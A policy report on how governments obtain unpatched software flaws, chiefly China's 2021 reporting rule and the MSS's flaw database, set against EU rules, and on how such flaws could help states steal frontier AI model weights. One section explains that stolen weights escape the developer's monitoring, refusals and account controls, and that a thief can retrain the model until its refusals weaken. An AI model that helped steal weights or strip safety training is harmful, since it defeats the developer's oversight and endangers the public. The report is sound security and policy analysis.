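# State control of software vulnerabilities and the risk of theft of frontier AI models

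## Why do states want unpatched software flaws, and why might they want an AI model?

Some software mistakes, called vulnerabilities or flaws, let a stranger make a computer do what its owner does not intend. Criminals use them to steal money, and governments use them to spy, support military operations and pursue suspects. Several governments have standing arrangements for finding flaws, buying them or making companies hand them over. A government that holds a flaw can tell the product's maker, who then repairs it for everyone, or keep it secret so its own hackers can use it. Some governments make this choice through a formal internal procedure called the equities process.

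A government that keeps software flaws secret may also be able to use them to steal a rival country's AI. A handful of companies, the frontier labs, develop the most capable AI models at great expense. The core of each finished model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies it has most of what they need to run the model. The labs keep these files on computers that run software that, like all software, has flaws.

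### Flaws, exploits and patches

A software flaw does no harm until someone writes and uses an exploit, which is code or a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. Writing one for a well-defended product is slow and expensive. The software's maker can respond with a patch, a corrected version that every owner then has to install. A known flaw is public and usually has a patch, though many owners will not have installed it. A zero-day is a flaw for which the maker has no fix yet. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to produce one.

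Definitions of a zero-day vary slightly. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study of the exploit trade for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, defines zero-days as flaws that the maker typically does not know about and has not fixed. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review, counts only flaws that attackers used before a public patch existed. The review lists 90 in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These totals leave out flaws that a government has found but not yet used, or has used without anyone noticing, so they are a poor guide to how many flaws governments hold.

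Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE, is a shared catalogue of publicly known software flaws that anyone can read, including attackers. The MITRE corporation has run it since 1999 with sponsorship from the US government, according to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, an introduction by the US standards agency NIST. MITRE and authorised companies and researchers in many countries give each flaw its own number, such as CVE-2025-55182, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

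### One flaw from discovery to patch

A researcher who finds a flaw and wants it fixed will usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), which means telling the maker privately, waiting for a fix, and then publishing. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. According to the guide, the process is meant to reduce the adversary's advantage while the flaw is being repaired.

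CVE-2025-55182 went through the early phases very fast. It was a flaw in React, free software that a great many websites run on, and it let a stranger run commands on a website's server without a password. It scored 10.0, the maximum on the standard severity scale. According to the timeline that React (2025) published with the fix, a researcher named Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw on 29 November 2025 through a program that rewards outsiders for such reports, run by Meta, the company behind React. Meta's security staff confirmed it the next day. By 1 December the developers had written a fix and were testing it with web hosting companies, which also put temporary protections in place. On 3 December the developers released the fix and published the flaw.

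The flaw was already in four releases of React before Davidson reported it, and an attacker who had spotted it and kept quiet would have faced no defence. For the next four days, a small but growing group knew about it: Davidson, Meta, the React team, the hosting companies and other software projects. CERT/CC warns that each additional party and each additional day of secrecy makes a leak more likely. Once the flaw was public, owners of affected systems had to install the fix before attackers reached them, and many did not. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, saw attempts to use the flaw within hours, according to its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, identified two China-linked groups among those who tried, according to TechCentral.ie's *State-linked groups target critical vulnerability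 in React Server Components* (2025), which also reported on 9 December that more than 77,600 internet addresses were still open to attack.

Installing a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside, so the advantage of knowing about a flaw early can last after the flaw is fixed. In *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell*, an account by Japan's computer emergency centre of a break-in through the React2Shell flaw, Kino and Yano (2026) advise owners to check for earlier compromise as well as patching, because a defaced web page may be only the visible part of the damage.

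Four days is unusually quick. In May 2025 a researcher won $100,000 at a hacking contest in Berlin by demonstrating a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. Microsoft released a patch about two months later, on 8 July, but it was incomplete. A Reuters timeline, published in Claims Journal as *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025), reported that attackers targeted around 100 organisations over one weekend, and a Dutch security firm later counted at least 400 victims. Microsoft dated the first attempts to 7 July, according to The Record's *Three hacking groups, two vulnerabilities and all eyes on China*. Because that was a day before the patch, the SharePoint flaw was a zero-day by Google's definition. The React attacks recorded here came after the fix, so they targeted a known flaw.

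### Why a state wants the secret ones

States want unknown flaws because of whom they target, even though known flaws evidently serve state-linked hackers well enough. A criminal can make a living from whoever is slow to patch, but an intelligence service usually wants to get into a particular ministry, laboratory or telephone company, which may patch promptly and watch its network closely. DeSombre Bernsen argues that a service will probably need zero-day exploits or other custom-made tools to enter valuable and well-guarded systems.

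Secrecy also lets the attacker work slowly. Sveva Vittoria Scenarelli, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, told The Record that before disclosure a group can run a quiet campaign against a few dozen high-value targets. Once a fix is on its way, she said, the group rushes to get into everything it can and picks out the useful victims afterwards. Consistent with this, just over half of the zero-days that Google tied to state espionage groups in 2025 were in security products and network-edge devices, such as routers, where owners often have little means of noticing an intruder.

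### Four ways to get them

A state can employ its own researchers to look for unpatched flaws. This gives it control over who knows about them, at least at first, but the work is slow. DeSombre Bernsen estimates that an exploit for a widely used product may take six to eighteen months of full-time effort.

A state can also buy flaws from private firms, including exploit brokers, who buy them from researchers and resell them. These firms supply governments that lack the staff or time to find flaws themselves, but the United States also increasingly buys from contractors, even though its own agencies are highly skilled. Google's figures suggest that this trade has become large. In 2025, for the first time, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, companies that sell hacking tools to governments, than to traditional state espionage groups. A buyer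 can rarely be sure that it is the only customer.

A third way for a state to obtain flaws is to require companies by law to report them to a government ministry, as China has done since 2021. Dakota Cary, who co-wrote a study of the rule, argued in The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* that this gives the state for free what it would otherwise have to find and buy. The evidence on how much of that material reaches China's hackers is disputed.

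A state may also learn of flaws early from a vendor or an ally. Microsoft gives selected security companies details of flaws, starting two weeks before the public fix, so that they can prepare defences, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro believes that a leak from this programme explains the SharePoint attacks. The timing fits, but nobody has publicly confirmed such a leak. DeSombre Bernsen thinks the United States probably obtains some tools through the Five Eyes, its intelligence partnership with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, though she infers this from their close cooperation in other matters.

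How long a state can use a flaw probably depends on which of these channels it came through. A vendor that gives early notice is already working on a fix, and the same is often true of a company that reports a flaw in its own product under a legal duty, so the state has only days or weeks. A flaw that the government's own staff found, or that it bought, may stay unknown to the vendor for much longer. A reporting law could therefore give a state many flaws that it can use only briefly, while research and purchase provide fewer flaws that stay usable for longer.

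### Why a stock spoils

States can't store flaws and exploits indefinitely. Cary's study compared flaws to raspberries, because "they go bad fast". An exploit works against particular versions of a product, and the next update may remove the flaw, sometimes without the maker ever recognising it as a danger. Other researchers may also find the flaw independently and report it, which DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees described as increasingly common now that a few large companies make most of the world's software. Making an exploit reliable takes testing, and the maker may find the flaw in the meantime. Using the exploit is also risky, because each attack gives defenders a chance to notice it.

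A state needs a steady supply of software flaws more than a large stockpile, so that it can keep replacing the ones it loses. Control over that supply may therefore matter more than the size of the stockpile at any one moment. Cary describes hackers who look up which systems a target runs and then search their database for flaws that match those versions. They can start that day if they find a match, but otherwise they may wait months for someone to develop a new tool, at considerable expense.

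### What there is to steal in an AI model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, passes text through a fixed structure of calculations called its architecture. The results depend on an enormous set of numbers called the model weights. During training, the model makes predictions over a vast body of text, and a procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve those predictions. When training ends, the weights contain everything the model has learned.

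The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts on how to protect model weights. It focused on weights because nearly all the costly ingredients of a model, namely computing power, data and research, go into producing them. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. RAND judged the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is a small amount of information that many employees must know, and an outsider might even infer it from the weights. It estimated that running a leading model then cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are long out of date, but the gap between training and running costs is still instructive.

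Theft also removes most of the developer's control over the model. An ordinary customer sends requests to the developer's computers, where the developer can record them, refuse some of them and close the account. A thief runs the copy on other machines, where the developer has none of these controls. The developer may have trained the model to decline dangerous requests, and the stolen weights include the effects of that training, but someone who holds them can train the model further until the refusals weaken. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy and may not know that one exists because, as SecurityWeek points out, a skilled intruder can take the weights and leave the original file untouched.

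The most obvious motive for a state is money. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, which means training their own models on the outputs of others. The agencies said this greatly shortened development and lowered training costs, and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware. The accusation comes from one side of a rivalry, and distillation doesn't involve taking a model's weights, but the accusation does suggest that Chinese companies strongly want faster and cheaper ways to build models. Distillation may also make theft less attractive, since a company that can copy much of a model's ability through its public service has less reason to risk a break-in. However, distillation copies only what the outputs reveal, and a developer can try to detect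 and block it.

The military and intelligence motive rests more on inference. Charrier and colleagues expect attackers to use AI to find flaws and write exploits faster. A state with its own copy of a strong model could do that work with no developer watching and add what it found to its stock of flaws, which might then help it steal another model. A copy would also let a state study its rival. SecurityWeek gives the example of a stolen fraud-detection model, which a criminal could examine to learn how to evade it. An intelligence service could do the same with a model that guards an opponent's networks.

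China-linked hackers already steal technical secrets to prepare for later attacks. Google attributes to them a 2025 campaign that targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code, which could help them find new flaws in those companies' products. AI model weights are also secrets stored on this kind of network. A state that controls the supply of unknown flaws can steal them more easily, though how much more easily is an open question.

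The value of a secret software flaw for stealing an AI model depends on how often intruders lack another way in. A state that can get in with a stolen password, a recruited employee or a known flaw that the lab was slow to patch gains little from a secret one. Against a lab that has closed those routes, a secret flaw might be decisive. The intruder must also get the model's weights out, and those of a frontier model run to terabytes. RAND counts this size as an advantage for defenders, because the intruder has to move all of that data past people who may be watching for it.

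## Does China's 48-hour reporting rule supply its hackers?

Since September 2021, companies that supply hardware or software in China have had to tell a government ministry about any flaw in their products within 48 hours of learning of it, usually before they have a fix. These reports can reach an office of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service. But nobody has publicly traced a flaw from these reports to an attack, and the MSS was gathering flaws in other ways for years before the rule existed. The rule probably helps China's hackers, but the evidence is thinner than many accounts suggest.

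### Who must report, and what researchers may not publish

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities in July 2021, jointly with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. *Dragon tails*, a study for the Atlantic Council (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), includes a full translation.

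Article 7 requires a "network product provider" that discovers or learns of a flaw in its product to check it at once and report it to MIIT's online platform within two days. The report must give the product's name, model and version, along with the flaw's technical characteristics, the harm it could do and how far that harm could spread. It does not have to include a working exploit. The provider must also repair the flaw promptly, warn users who need to act and, if the fault lies in another company's component, tell that company. The deadline runs from when the provider learns of the flaw, so details that an outside researcher reports privately can reach MIIT two days later.

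Organisations that only run networks must fix flaws in their own systems, but the regulations do not require them to report to MIIT. Independent researchers have no duty to report either, but Article 9 limits what they may publish. They may not reveal a flaw before the provider has a fix, unless MIIT and the police ministry assess the case and publish the flaw themselves. They may not release tools built to exploit a flaw, exaggerate its danger or, during major national events, publish anything about flaws without police consent. They also may not give an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's provider. A Chinese researcher can therefore tell Apple about a flaw in an iPhone, but cannot take it to a foreign contest or security company first.

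Scott and colleagues found the text vague on several points that determine how much reaches MIIT. The rule sets no minimum severity, and it does not explain how the duty applies to multinational companies with offices in China or to free software that many parties maintain. They suspect the vagueness lets officials enforce the rule when it suits them, and they doubt MIIT can handle the volume of reports the rule seems to require.

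The original penalties were modest. Providers faced fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $74,000), and only if they refused to correct their conduct or caused serious harm, according to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a commentary by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. Researchers who broke the publishing rules faced fines of up to 100,000 yuan.

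### From the ministry to an intelligence office

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) uses the regulations, government websites, the charters of Chinese flaw databases and the membership lists of participating companies to work out where a report goes next.

MIIT's platform sorts reports into five databases, covering general network products, industrial control systems, Chinese-made products for government use, connected vehicles and mobile apps. It publishes none of them, and only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can log in. Article 7 requires the platform to share the reports simultaneously with CNCERT/CC, the national centre that coordinates responses to computer emergencies, and a notification centre under the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry hacks targets inside China and could use the flaws for surveillance or police work.

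CNCERT/CC runs a public database, the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD), and shares its data with partner organisations whose stated job is to build the information into security services for their customers. Cary and Del Rosso found that these partners included the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau, a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies both attack and defence, and Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that they connect to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

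The charters and lists show that these partners may receive flaw data, but not which reports they get, in how much detail or how soon. Cary and Del Rosso argue that organisations with hacking missions would be negligent not to give their operators what they can see. That is a fair guess about how an intelligence service behaves, but no outsider has seen it happen.

The value of such a report also depends on how soon the maker fixes the flaw. Cary and Del Rosso cite a finding by the security company Mandiant that in 2018 and 2019 an average of nine days passed between a report and a patch. They caution that the interval in China is unknown. If it is similar, and a company uses its full two days, hackers would have about a week before the fix, plus however long owners take to install it. They would have had even less time with the React flaw described earlier. If the rule had applied, Meta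 would have had to report the flaw to MIIT by 1 December 2025, two days before the fix came out. The gap is much longer when a maker needs two months, as Microsoft did with SharePoint. A week may be enough to make use of a simple flaw, but DeSombre Bernsen estimates that an exploit against a widely used, well-defended product takes six to eighteen months.

A flaw that the maker never hears about would be worth much more, and the regulations allow this. Article 10 encourages researchers to report flaws to any of four state platforms, one of which belongs to the MSS, and no article requires those platforms to tell the maker. Cary and Del Rosso think makers are being left out. One foreign company that submits its own flaws to MIIT told them that it received no reports in return and that reports from China had dropped sharply. CNVD listed a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems,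 the computers that run factories and power stations, between 2018 and 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso reason that if MIIT had alerted the makers, the makers would have fixed the flaws and CNVD would have published them.

That argument rests on one company's experience and one database. Officials may instead have become more cautious about publishing, or researchers may have found fewer flaws of this kind. Scott and colleagues looked for the same effect on a larger scale by counting how often five foreign suppliers publicly credited Chinese organisations with finding flaws. They found no change in credits from Apple or VMware that matched the rule's timetable. F5 had credited no Chinese organisations, and the fall in Red Hat's credits began in 2017, well before the rule.

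Microsoft's credits to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July, around the time a draft containing the reporting duty first became public. Scott and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the earlier data and predicted about 27 credits a month from then on, but the actual average was under 11. Nearly all of the fall came from one company, Qihoo 360, which earned 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020 and 11 afterwards. The US government had put Qihoo 360 on a trade restriction list on 5 June 2020, and Scott and colleagues think this is a more likely cause of the fall than the draft rule.

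Their data include less than a year with the rule in force and count only flaws that the maker went on to publish. Still, Chinese researchers evidently kept reporting to foreign makers, which weakens the idea that the rule mainly diverts flaws from makers to the state. Their continued reporting is compatible with the state receiving a copy of what makers also receive.

### The MSS's own database

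The MSS also has a supply of flaws that does not depend on the 2021 rule. It runs its own flaw database, the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security, or CNNVD. In 2017, Recorded Future's *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* reported that the database had the same building, floor and telephone numbers as an MSS office that tests software, and concluded that the two were separate in name only. A 2009 State Department cable, which Recorded Future has also cited, reported a belief that flaws from the office's testing might serve intelligence operations.

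Private security companies join the CNNVD as "technical support units" and must supply it with flaws to remain members. Their number grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculated that these 151 companies employ at least 1,190 people who look for flaws and give the MSS at least 1,955 flaws a year, of which at least 141 are critical, the highest severity grade.

These figures are minimums calculated from the membership rules. Nobody has counted the actual submissions. The CNNVD's handbook divides members into three tiers. A company in the top tier must employ at least twenty flaw researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. It must also warn the CNNVD of at least ten critical flaws it has seen attackers use. The lower tiers have lighter quotas. Cary and Del Rosso multiplied each tier's quota by the number of companies in it and added the results.

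The true total could be higher, since companies may exceed their quotas, or lower, if the MSS does not enforce them. A flaw submitted by two companies would also be counted twice. The quotas do not show how many of the flaws are unknown to the product's maker, and those are the most useful to a hacker. The database's public entries don't help answer this, because every entry that Cary and Del Rosso examined matched information already available elsewhere, and none credited a member company. They consider it almost certain that the MSS assesses the submissions for use in hacking.

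Many companies supply more than one database. Of the 103 companies that Cary and Del Rosso identified as contributors to MIIT's platform, 48 also contribute to the CNNVD. So do 17 of the 26 companies that CNCERT/CC ranked as technical supporters in 2020. The MSS was therefore probably already getting many of the flaws that Chinese security firms find. The 2021 rule added the flaws that companies find in their own products or hear about from outsiders, which the state had previously received only if someone volunteered them. The overlap also suggests some rivalry, and ministries competing for the same reports may not share them as readily as the regulations assume.

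### Contests and the Log4j case

The Chinese government was trying to keep knowledge of software flaws inside China before it made reporting compulsory. In 2017, according to Cary and Del Rosso, the Ministry of Public Security stopped Chinese researchers from travelling to foreign hacking contests. Chinese teams had dominated these contests, and software makers could then fix the flaws the teams demonstrated. The head of Qihoo 360 called flaws "important strategic resources" that should stay in China. Another company, Beijing Chaitin, told reporters that it would prioritize submitting flaws to the CNNVD instead.

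China then set up its own contest, the Tianfu Cup. In October 2021 a contestant revealed a flaw in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, and Microsoft saw attackers using it within days of the event. This is one of the fastest known cases of Chinese research leading to an attack, and the contest has no connection with the reporting duty in Article 7.

The rule's best-known test came a few weeks later, with a flaw in Log4j, a free software component that records events inside other programs. By one estimate, the flaw exposed a tenth of the world's digital systems. On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, privately reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. By 9 December he had warned Apache that people were discussing the flaw online. Later that month MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud from its information-sharing partnership for six months,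 apparently because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

By the standards of coordinated disclosure, Alibaba had behaved well, and the legal basis for punishing it is unclear. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that MIIT had more likely relied on a clause in Alibaba's partnership contract than on the regulations, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the same. Article 7 of the regulations places the duty to report on a product's provider. Apache provides Log4j, so Alibaba could count as a provider only for its own products that contained it. Cary and Del Rosso took the case as a sign that companies must also report flaws they find in other people's products. If MIIT enforces the rule that way, it covers much more than its wording suggests, including flaws found by the large research teams at China's technology companies.

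The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US Department of Homeland Security had set up to study major incidents, spoke with the Chinese government and "did not find evidence" that China had exploited its early knowledge of Log4j, according to The Record's *Microsoft accuses China of abusing vulnerability disclosure requirements*. This doesn't tell us much about the rule, because the board had little means of seeing inside the MSS, and MIIT's complaint was that it had not heard in time.

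### What delayed publication can prove

The strongest evidence that the MSS has run a flaw database to serve its own needs predates the rule by four years. Recorded Future compared the CNNVD with its American counterpart, the National Vulnerability Database. Both list flaws that are already public. The Chinese database was usually faster, listing flaws an average of 13 days after disclosure, compared with 33 days for the American one.

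Recorded Future then looked for exceptions among 17,940 flaws that both databases had listed between September 2015 and September 2017. It found 268 that the American database had listed within six days and the Chinese one only after more than 28. High-severity flaws made up 43 percent of this group, compared with about a third of all flaws. One of the 268 was in Microsoft Office, and the CNNVD listed it 57 days after disclosure, while a suspected Chinese state group was using it. Another was a hidden function in Android phone software that sent users' text messages to a server in China. The CNNVD listed it 236 days after the American database did. Recorded Future concluded that the MSS was probably holding back serious flaws while it judged their value for intelligence work.

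Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* reported in March 2018 that the CNNVD had backdated 267 of the 268 flaws between October 2017 and February 2018. It moved their publication dates back by an average of 57 days, which erased the delays. The company checked some of the other flaws and found no altered dates. This pattern is hard to explain as routine maintenance. The people running the database evidently wanted to hide the delays, which makes an innocent reason for the delays less likely.

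Another of Recorded Future's tests is less convincing. The company took 32 flaws that Chinese state groups' malware had exploited and found that the American database had listed 31 of them before the CNNVD, which would usually have been first for about 13. But the CNNVD had listed 30 of the 32 within six days, faster than its own average. Recorded Future also ran the comparison on 13 flaws linked to the hacking tools of America's National Security Agency, and the American database was first for 11. With samples this small, a gap between 31 out of 32 and 11 out of 13 would arise by chance about one time in five. The American database may simply be quick to list the kind of flaw that intelligence services use.

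All of these flaws were public before either database listed them, so a delay at the CNNVD could keep some Chinese and neighbouring users uninformed for longer but could not give the MSS secret knowledge of the flaws. Recorded Future's work makes it likely that the MSS lets its intelligence interests influence what the CNNVD publishes. It cannot show that the MSS passes unpublished reports to hackers, which is what people now claim about the 2021 rule.

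### Microsoft's claim and Google's counts

Microsoft (2022) wrote in its yearly report on digital threats that greater use of zero-days by China-based groups over the previous year "likely reflects" the first full year of compulsory reporting. Cary and Del Rosso treat this as evidence that the rule is supplying hackers, though they caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

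Microsoft published no count of Chinese zero-days to support the claim. Its chart of publicly disclosed zero-days used by all attackers peaks at 33 in the first half of 2021, before the rule took effect, and falls to 24 and 17 in the next two half-years. Microsoft also wrongly described the rule as requiring reports to the government before the product's owner hears of the flaw, when Article 7 requires the owner to make the report.

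Microsoft's case rests mostly on five flaws that it said Chinese state groups were the first to use. A group was already exploiting one of them, in SolarWinds software, in July 2021, two months before the rule took effect. One of two flaws in Zoho's products became public on 6 September 2021, five days after the rule began. The Exchange flaw came from the Tianfu Cup. The remaining two are the other Zoho flaw, which a group was using in late October 2021, and one in Atlassian's Confluence, an office collaboration tool, which a Chinese group probably had about four days before it became public in June 2022. Their timing would fit a leak from MIIT, but Microsoft offered no evidence that anyone had reported either flaw there. The newsletter Risky Biz News noted at the time that nobody had found solid evidence for the theory that China was stockpiling reported flaws.

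In Google's yearly review, Charrier and colleagues attributed 12 of the 100 zero-days they tracked in 2023 to Chinese espionage groups, 5 of 78 in 2024 and at least 10 of 90 in 2025. These counts show no steady rise, and with numbers this small a single busy group can double a year's figure. The counts also all come from after the rule began in September 2021, so they cannot show whether it made a difference at that point. China led all other states in 2025, but it has done so for nearly a decade, including about five years before the rule.

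Google's counts leave out flaws that nobody has used or noticed. They combine Google's own investigations with outside reports that it considers reliable but cannot always confirm, and Google warns that it probably undercounts attacks on network-edge devices, which Chinese groups favour.

Google counts a flaw only if it was exploited before the patch. Its count would therefore also miss a group that used an early report to prepare quietly and then attacked on the day of the patch. Charrier and colleagues find that Chinese groups are exploiting newly published flaws sooner than they used to, and attribute this to faster development and to groups sharing exploits with one another. Early access through MIIT would produce the same pattern, and so would Microsoft's practice of warning selected security companies before a patch.

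### Other explanations

China's hackers could have become more productive without the rule. The number of companies supplying the CNNVD grew tenfold in seven years, one sign of a larger private industry that finds flaws and sells hacking services to the state. In 2017 the government also began funding contests to automate finding and exploiting flaws. Both developments started before reporting became compulsory and would have increased the supply of flaws anyway.

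Chinese groups have also moved towards easier targets. Recorded Future (2023) described their focus on poorly monitored devices that face the public internet. Companies have installed more of these devices. Google counted 21 zero-days in security and networking products in 2025 and found that many came from basic, avoidable design mistakes. A competent research team that specialises in these devices can find such flaws without a ministry telling it where to look.

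When investigators get better at finding attacks, the count rises even if the attackers do nothing new. But Charrier and colleagues think that attackers have also become better at hiding, so attacks could be increasing even if the count stays flat.

It is also unclear how many companies obey the rule. Cary and Del Rosso found a handful of foreign firms on the membership list of MIIT's database for industrial control systems, but acknowledge that their information was incomplete. A multinational that reports nothing, or only flaws it has already fixed, contributes no secret flaws. CNVD's publications fell after 2021. The state may have been keeping more to itself, as Cary and Del Rosso suspect for industrial systems, or CNVD may simply have begun waiting for patches, as the rule requires of researchers. CNVD was still publishing flaws in 2025. Its weekly bulletin, *信息安全漏洞周报* (2025), recorded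 260 for the week of 6 to 12 January, half of them of high severity.

The rule seems most likely to have added a source of short-lived flaws to the larger supply the MSS already had. How much this matters depends on how often MIIT or the MSS learns of a flaw that the maker does not know about. The only evidence on that is one unnamed company's account and the drop in a single database.

### The official purpose, and the rule in 2026

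The Chinese government presents the rule as a defensive measure. A 2019 draft, in DigiChina's *Translation*, gave its aims as prompt patching and better protection, and the final text speaks of preventing security risks. Much of the rule fits that description. It obliges companies to fix flaws and warn users, encourages them to reward researchers, and bans the use of flaws to endanger networks. Cary and Del Rosso accept that the reports could help defenders. If Chinese security companies can read them, they can start detecting attacks on a flaw before its patch exists, an advantage that most American companies lack. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the companies have this access. A database that helps defenders would be equally useful to attackers, so the MSS can benefit even if the government sincerely intends the rule to be defensive.

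The rule remains in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists it as such, and Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) include it among China's current cybersecurity rules in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners. However, China's legislature amended the rule's parent law, the Cybersecurity Law, in October 2025. The new version took effect on 1 January 2026, the date on the copy kept by NIAID, an American health agency (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026).

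CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that Article 24 requires providers to remedy flaws immediately and report them to the authorities "in accordance with regulations". The two-day limit therefore still comes from the 2021 rule. Article 32 allows government departments to use information from their cybersecurity work only for safeguarding cybersecurity. On its face this forbids giving flaw reports to hackers, but outsiders cannot check whether officials obey it. Article 30 requires network operators to give technical help to the police and to national security agencies that are acting lawfully, so the MSS can also approach companies directly.

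The biggest change is in the penalties. A provider that fails to fix or report a flaw still ordinarily faces a fine of at most 500,000 yuan. If the failure has severe consequences, such as a large data leak, the maximum is now 2 million yuan, and in the worst cases 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million). The maximum fine for unlawfully publishing information about flaws is now 1 million yuan, ten times the old maximum, and higher if the consequences are severe. Companies therefore have more reason to report than they did when Cary and Del Rosso found only a handful of foreign firms doing so, and MIIT may now be learning of flaws that it would have missed in 2023.

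## Do European rules and vendors' early warnings carry the same risk?

Since September 2026, European law has also required companies to report software flaws to governments, but only flaws that attackers are already using. These reports are much less useful to a government's hackers than the ones China collects. Security researchers still objected that the reports would create a list of unpatched flaws worth stealing. Some software makers also voluntarily share details of flaws before releasing a fix. Microsoft's programme for doing so may have leaked before the SharePoint attacks of July 2025, though nobody has proved it.

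### Flaws that attackers already use

The European Union passed the Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024. It covers "products with digital elements", a category that includes most software and connected devices sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based. Its duty to report flaws began on 11 September 2026.

The reporting duty applies to "actively exploited" vulnerabilities. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, defines these as flaws for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used them without the system owner's permission. A flaw that a researcher finds in good faith does not count. If the Act had applied in 2025, Meta would not have had to report the React flaw when Lachlan Davidson told the company about it, because nobody was known to be exploiting it.

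A maker has 24 hours from learning of the attacks to send an early warning, which needs little more than notice that attackers are exploiting the flaw and a list of the countries where the product is sold. Within 72 hours it must describe the product, the "general nature" of the flaw and the exploit, and any steps users can take. It must send the full description, with whatever it knows about the attackers, within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. China's rule, by contrast, requires the product version and the flaw's technical characteristics within 48 hours.

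The manufacturer sends the report to ENISA and, at the same time, to the national response team of the country where it makes most of its security decisions. That team passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is sold, and gives market regulators the information they need to enforce the Act. If the product is sold throughout the EU, 27 national teams receive the report. The manufacturer must also warn affected users, and if it is slow, the national teams may warn them instead.

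A company can't withhold a report from the national team that first receives it, but that team may delay passing it on. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) allows a delay if, for example, the company expects a fix within 72 hours or the report contains enough for an unskilled attacker to build an exploit. The team may also leave out another country's team if hackers have breached that team or it seems unable to keep secrets, and may stop sharing through the reporting platform if hackers breach the platform.

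ENISA normally sees the full report even when other countries do not. It receives only an outline if the maker states that attackers have used the flaw in just one member state, that sharing would harm that state's "essential interests", or that sharing would create an imminent high risk. ENISA can then recommend wider sharing but cannot order it. The "essential interests" ground gives a national government some room to keep a report to itself, but the maker has to invoke it.

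### The same flaw under both rules

The SharePoint flaw shows how much the trigger for reporting matters. A researcher demonstrated the flaw in May 2025, so a rule like China's would have required Microsoft to report it that month, nearly two months before the patch. Under the European rule, Microsoft would have had nothing to report until it learned of attacks, and the first known attempts came the day before the patch.

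The European rule should also produce far fewer reports of unpatched flaws than China's system. Google counted 90 zero-days exploited worldwide in 2025, which suggests that each year European officials will learn of dozens of flaws, or perhaps a few hundred, before a fix exists. Companies that supply the Chinese intelligence service's own database must report at least 1,955 flaws a year to it, though some of those may already be public.

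The two systems also treat the product's maker differently. China's state platforms need not tell the maker about a flaw that a researcher reports to them. Under the European Act, if an outsider reports an exploited flaw, the national team must inform the maker without undue delay. The Act also lets anyone report a flaw that nobody has exploited, but its article on voluntary reports does not require the team to tell the maker about those. This part of the European system most resembles China's, but ENISA has not yet opened the platform to voluntary reports.

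China's written limit on use is clearer than Europe's. Its Cybersecurity Law restricts flaw reports to defensive purposes, though outsiders cannot check whether officials obey it. The European articles on reporting require officials to share unpatched flaws securely and only with those who need to know, but they do not forbid a national team from passing a report to its country's intelligence service. Each country's own laws and oversight determine whether a team may do so.

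### The researchers' objection

Civil society groups and security experts objected to the reporting duty while the Act was still a proposal. EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less*, an open letter from June 2023, warned that dozens of agencies could end up holding live databases of unpatched software. In October, a group of experts made the same case to the European commissioner responsible, the Spanish government and the European Parliament's lead negotiator. One signatory, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, supported the Act in general but wanted lawmakers to reconsider this duty, according to Digital Watch's *Cybersecurity experts raise concerns over vulnerability disclosure requirements*.

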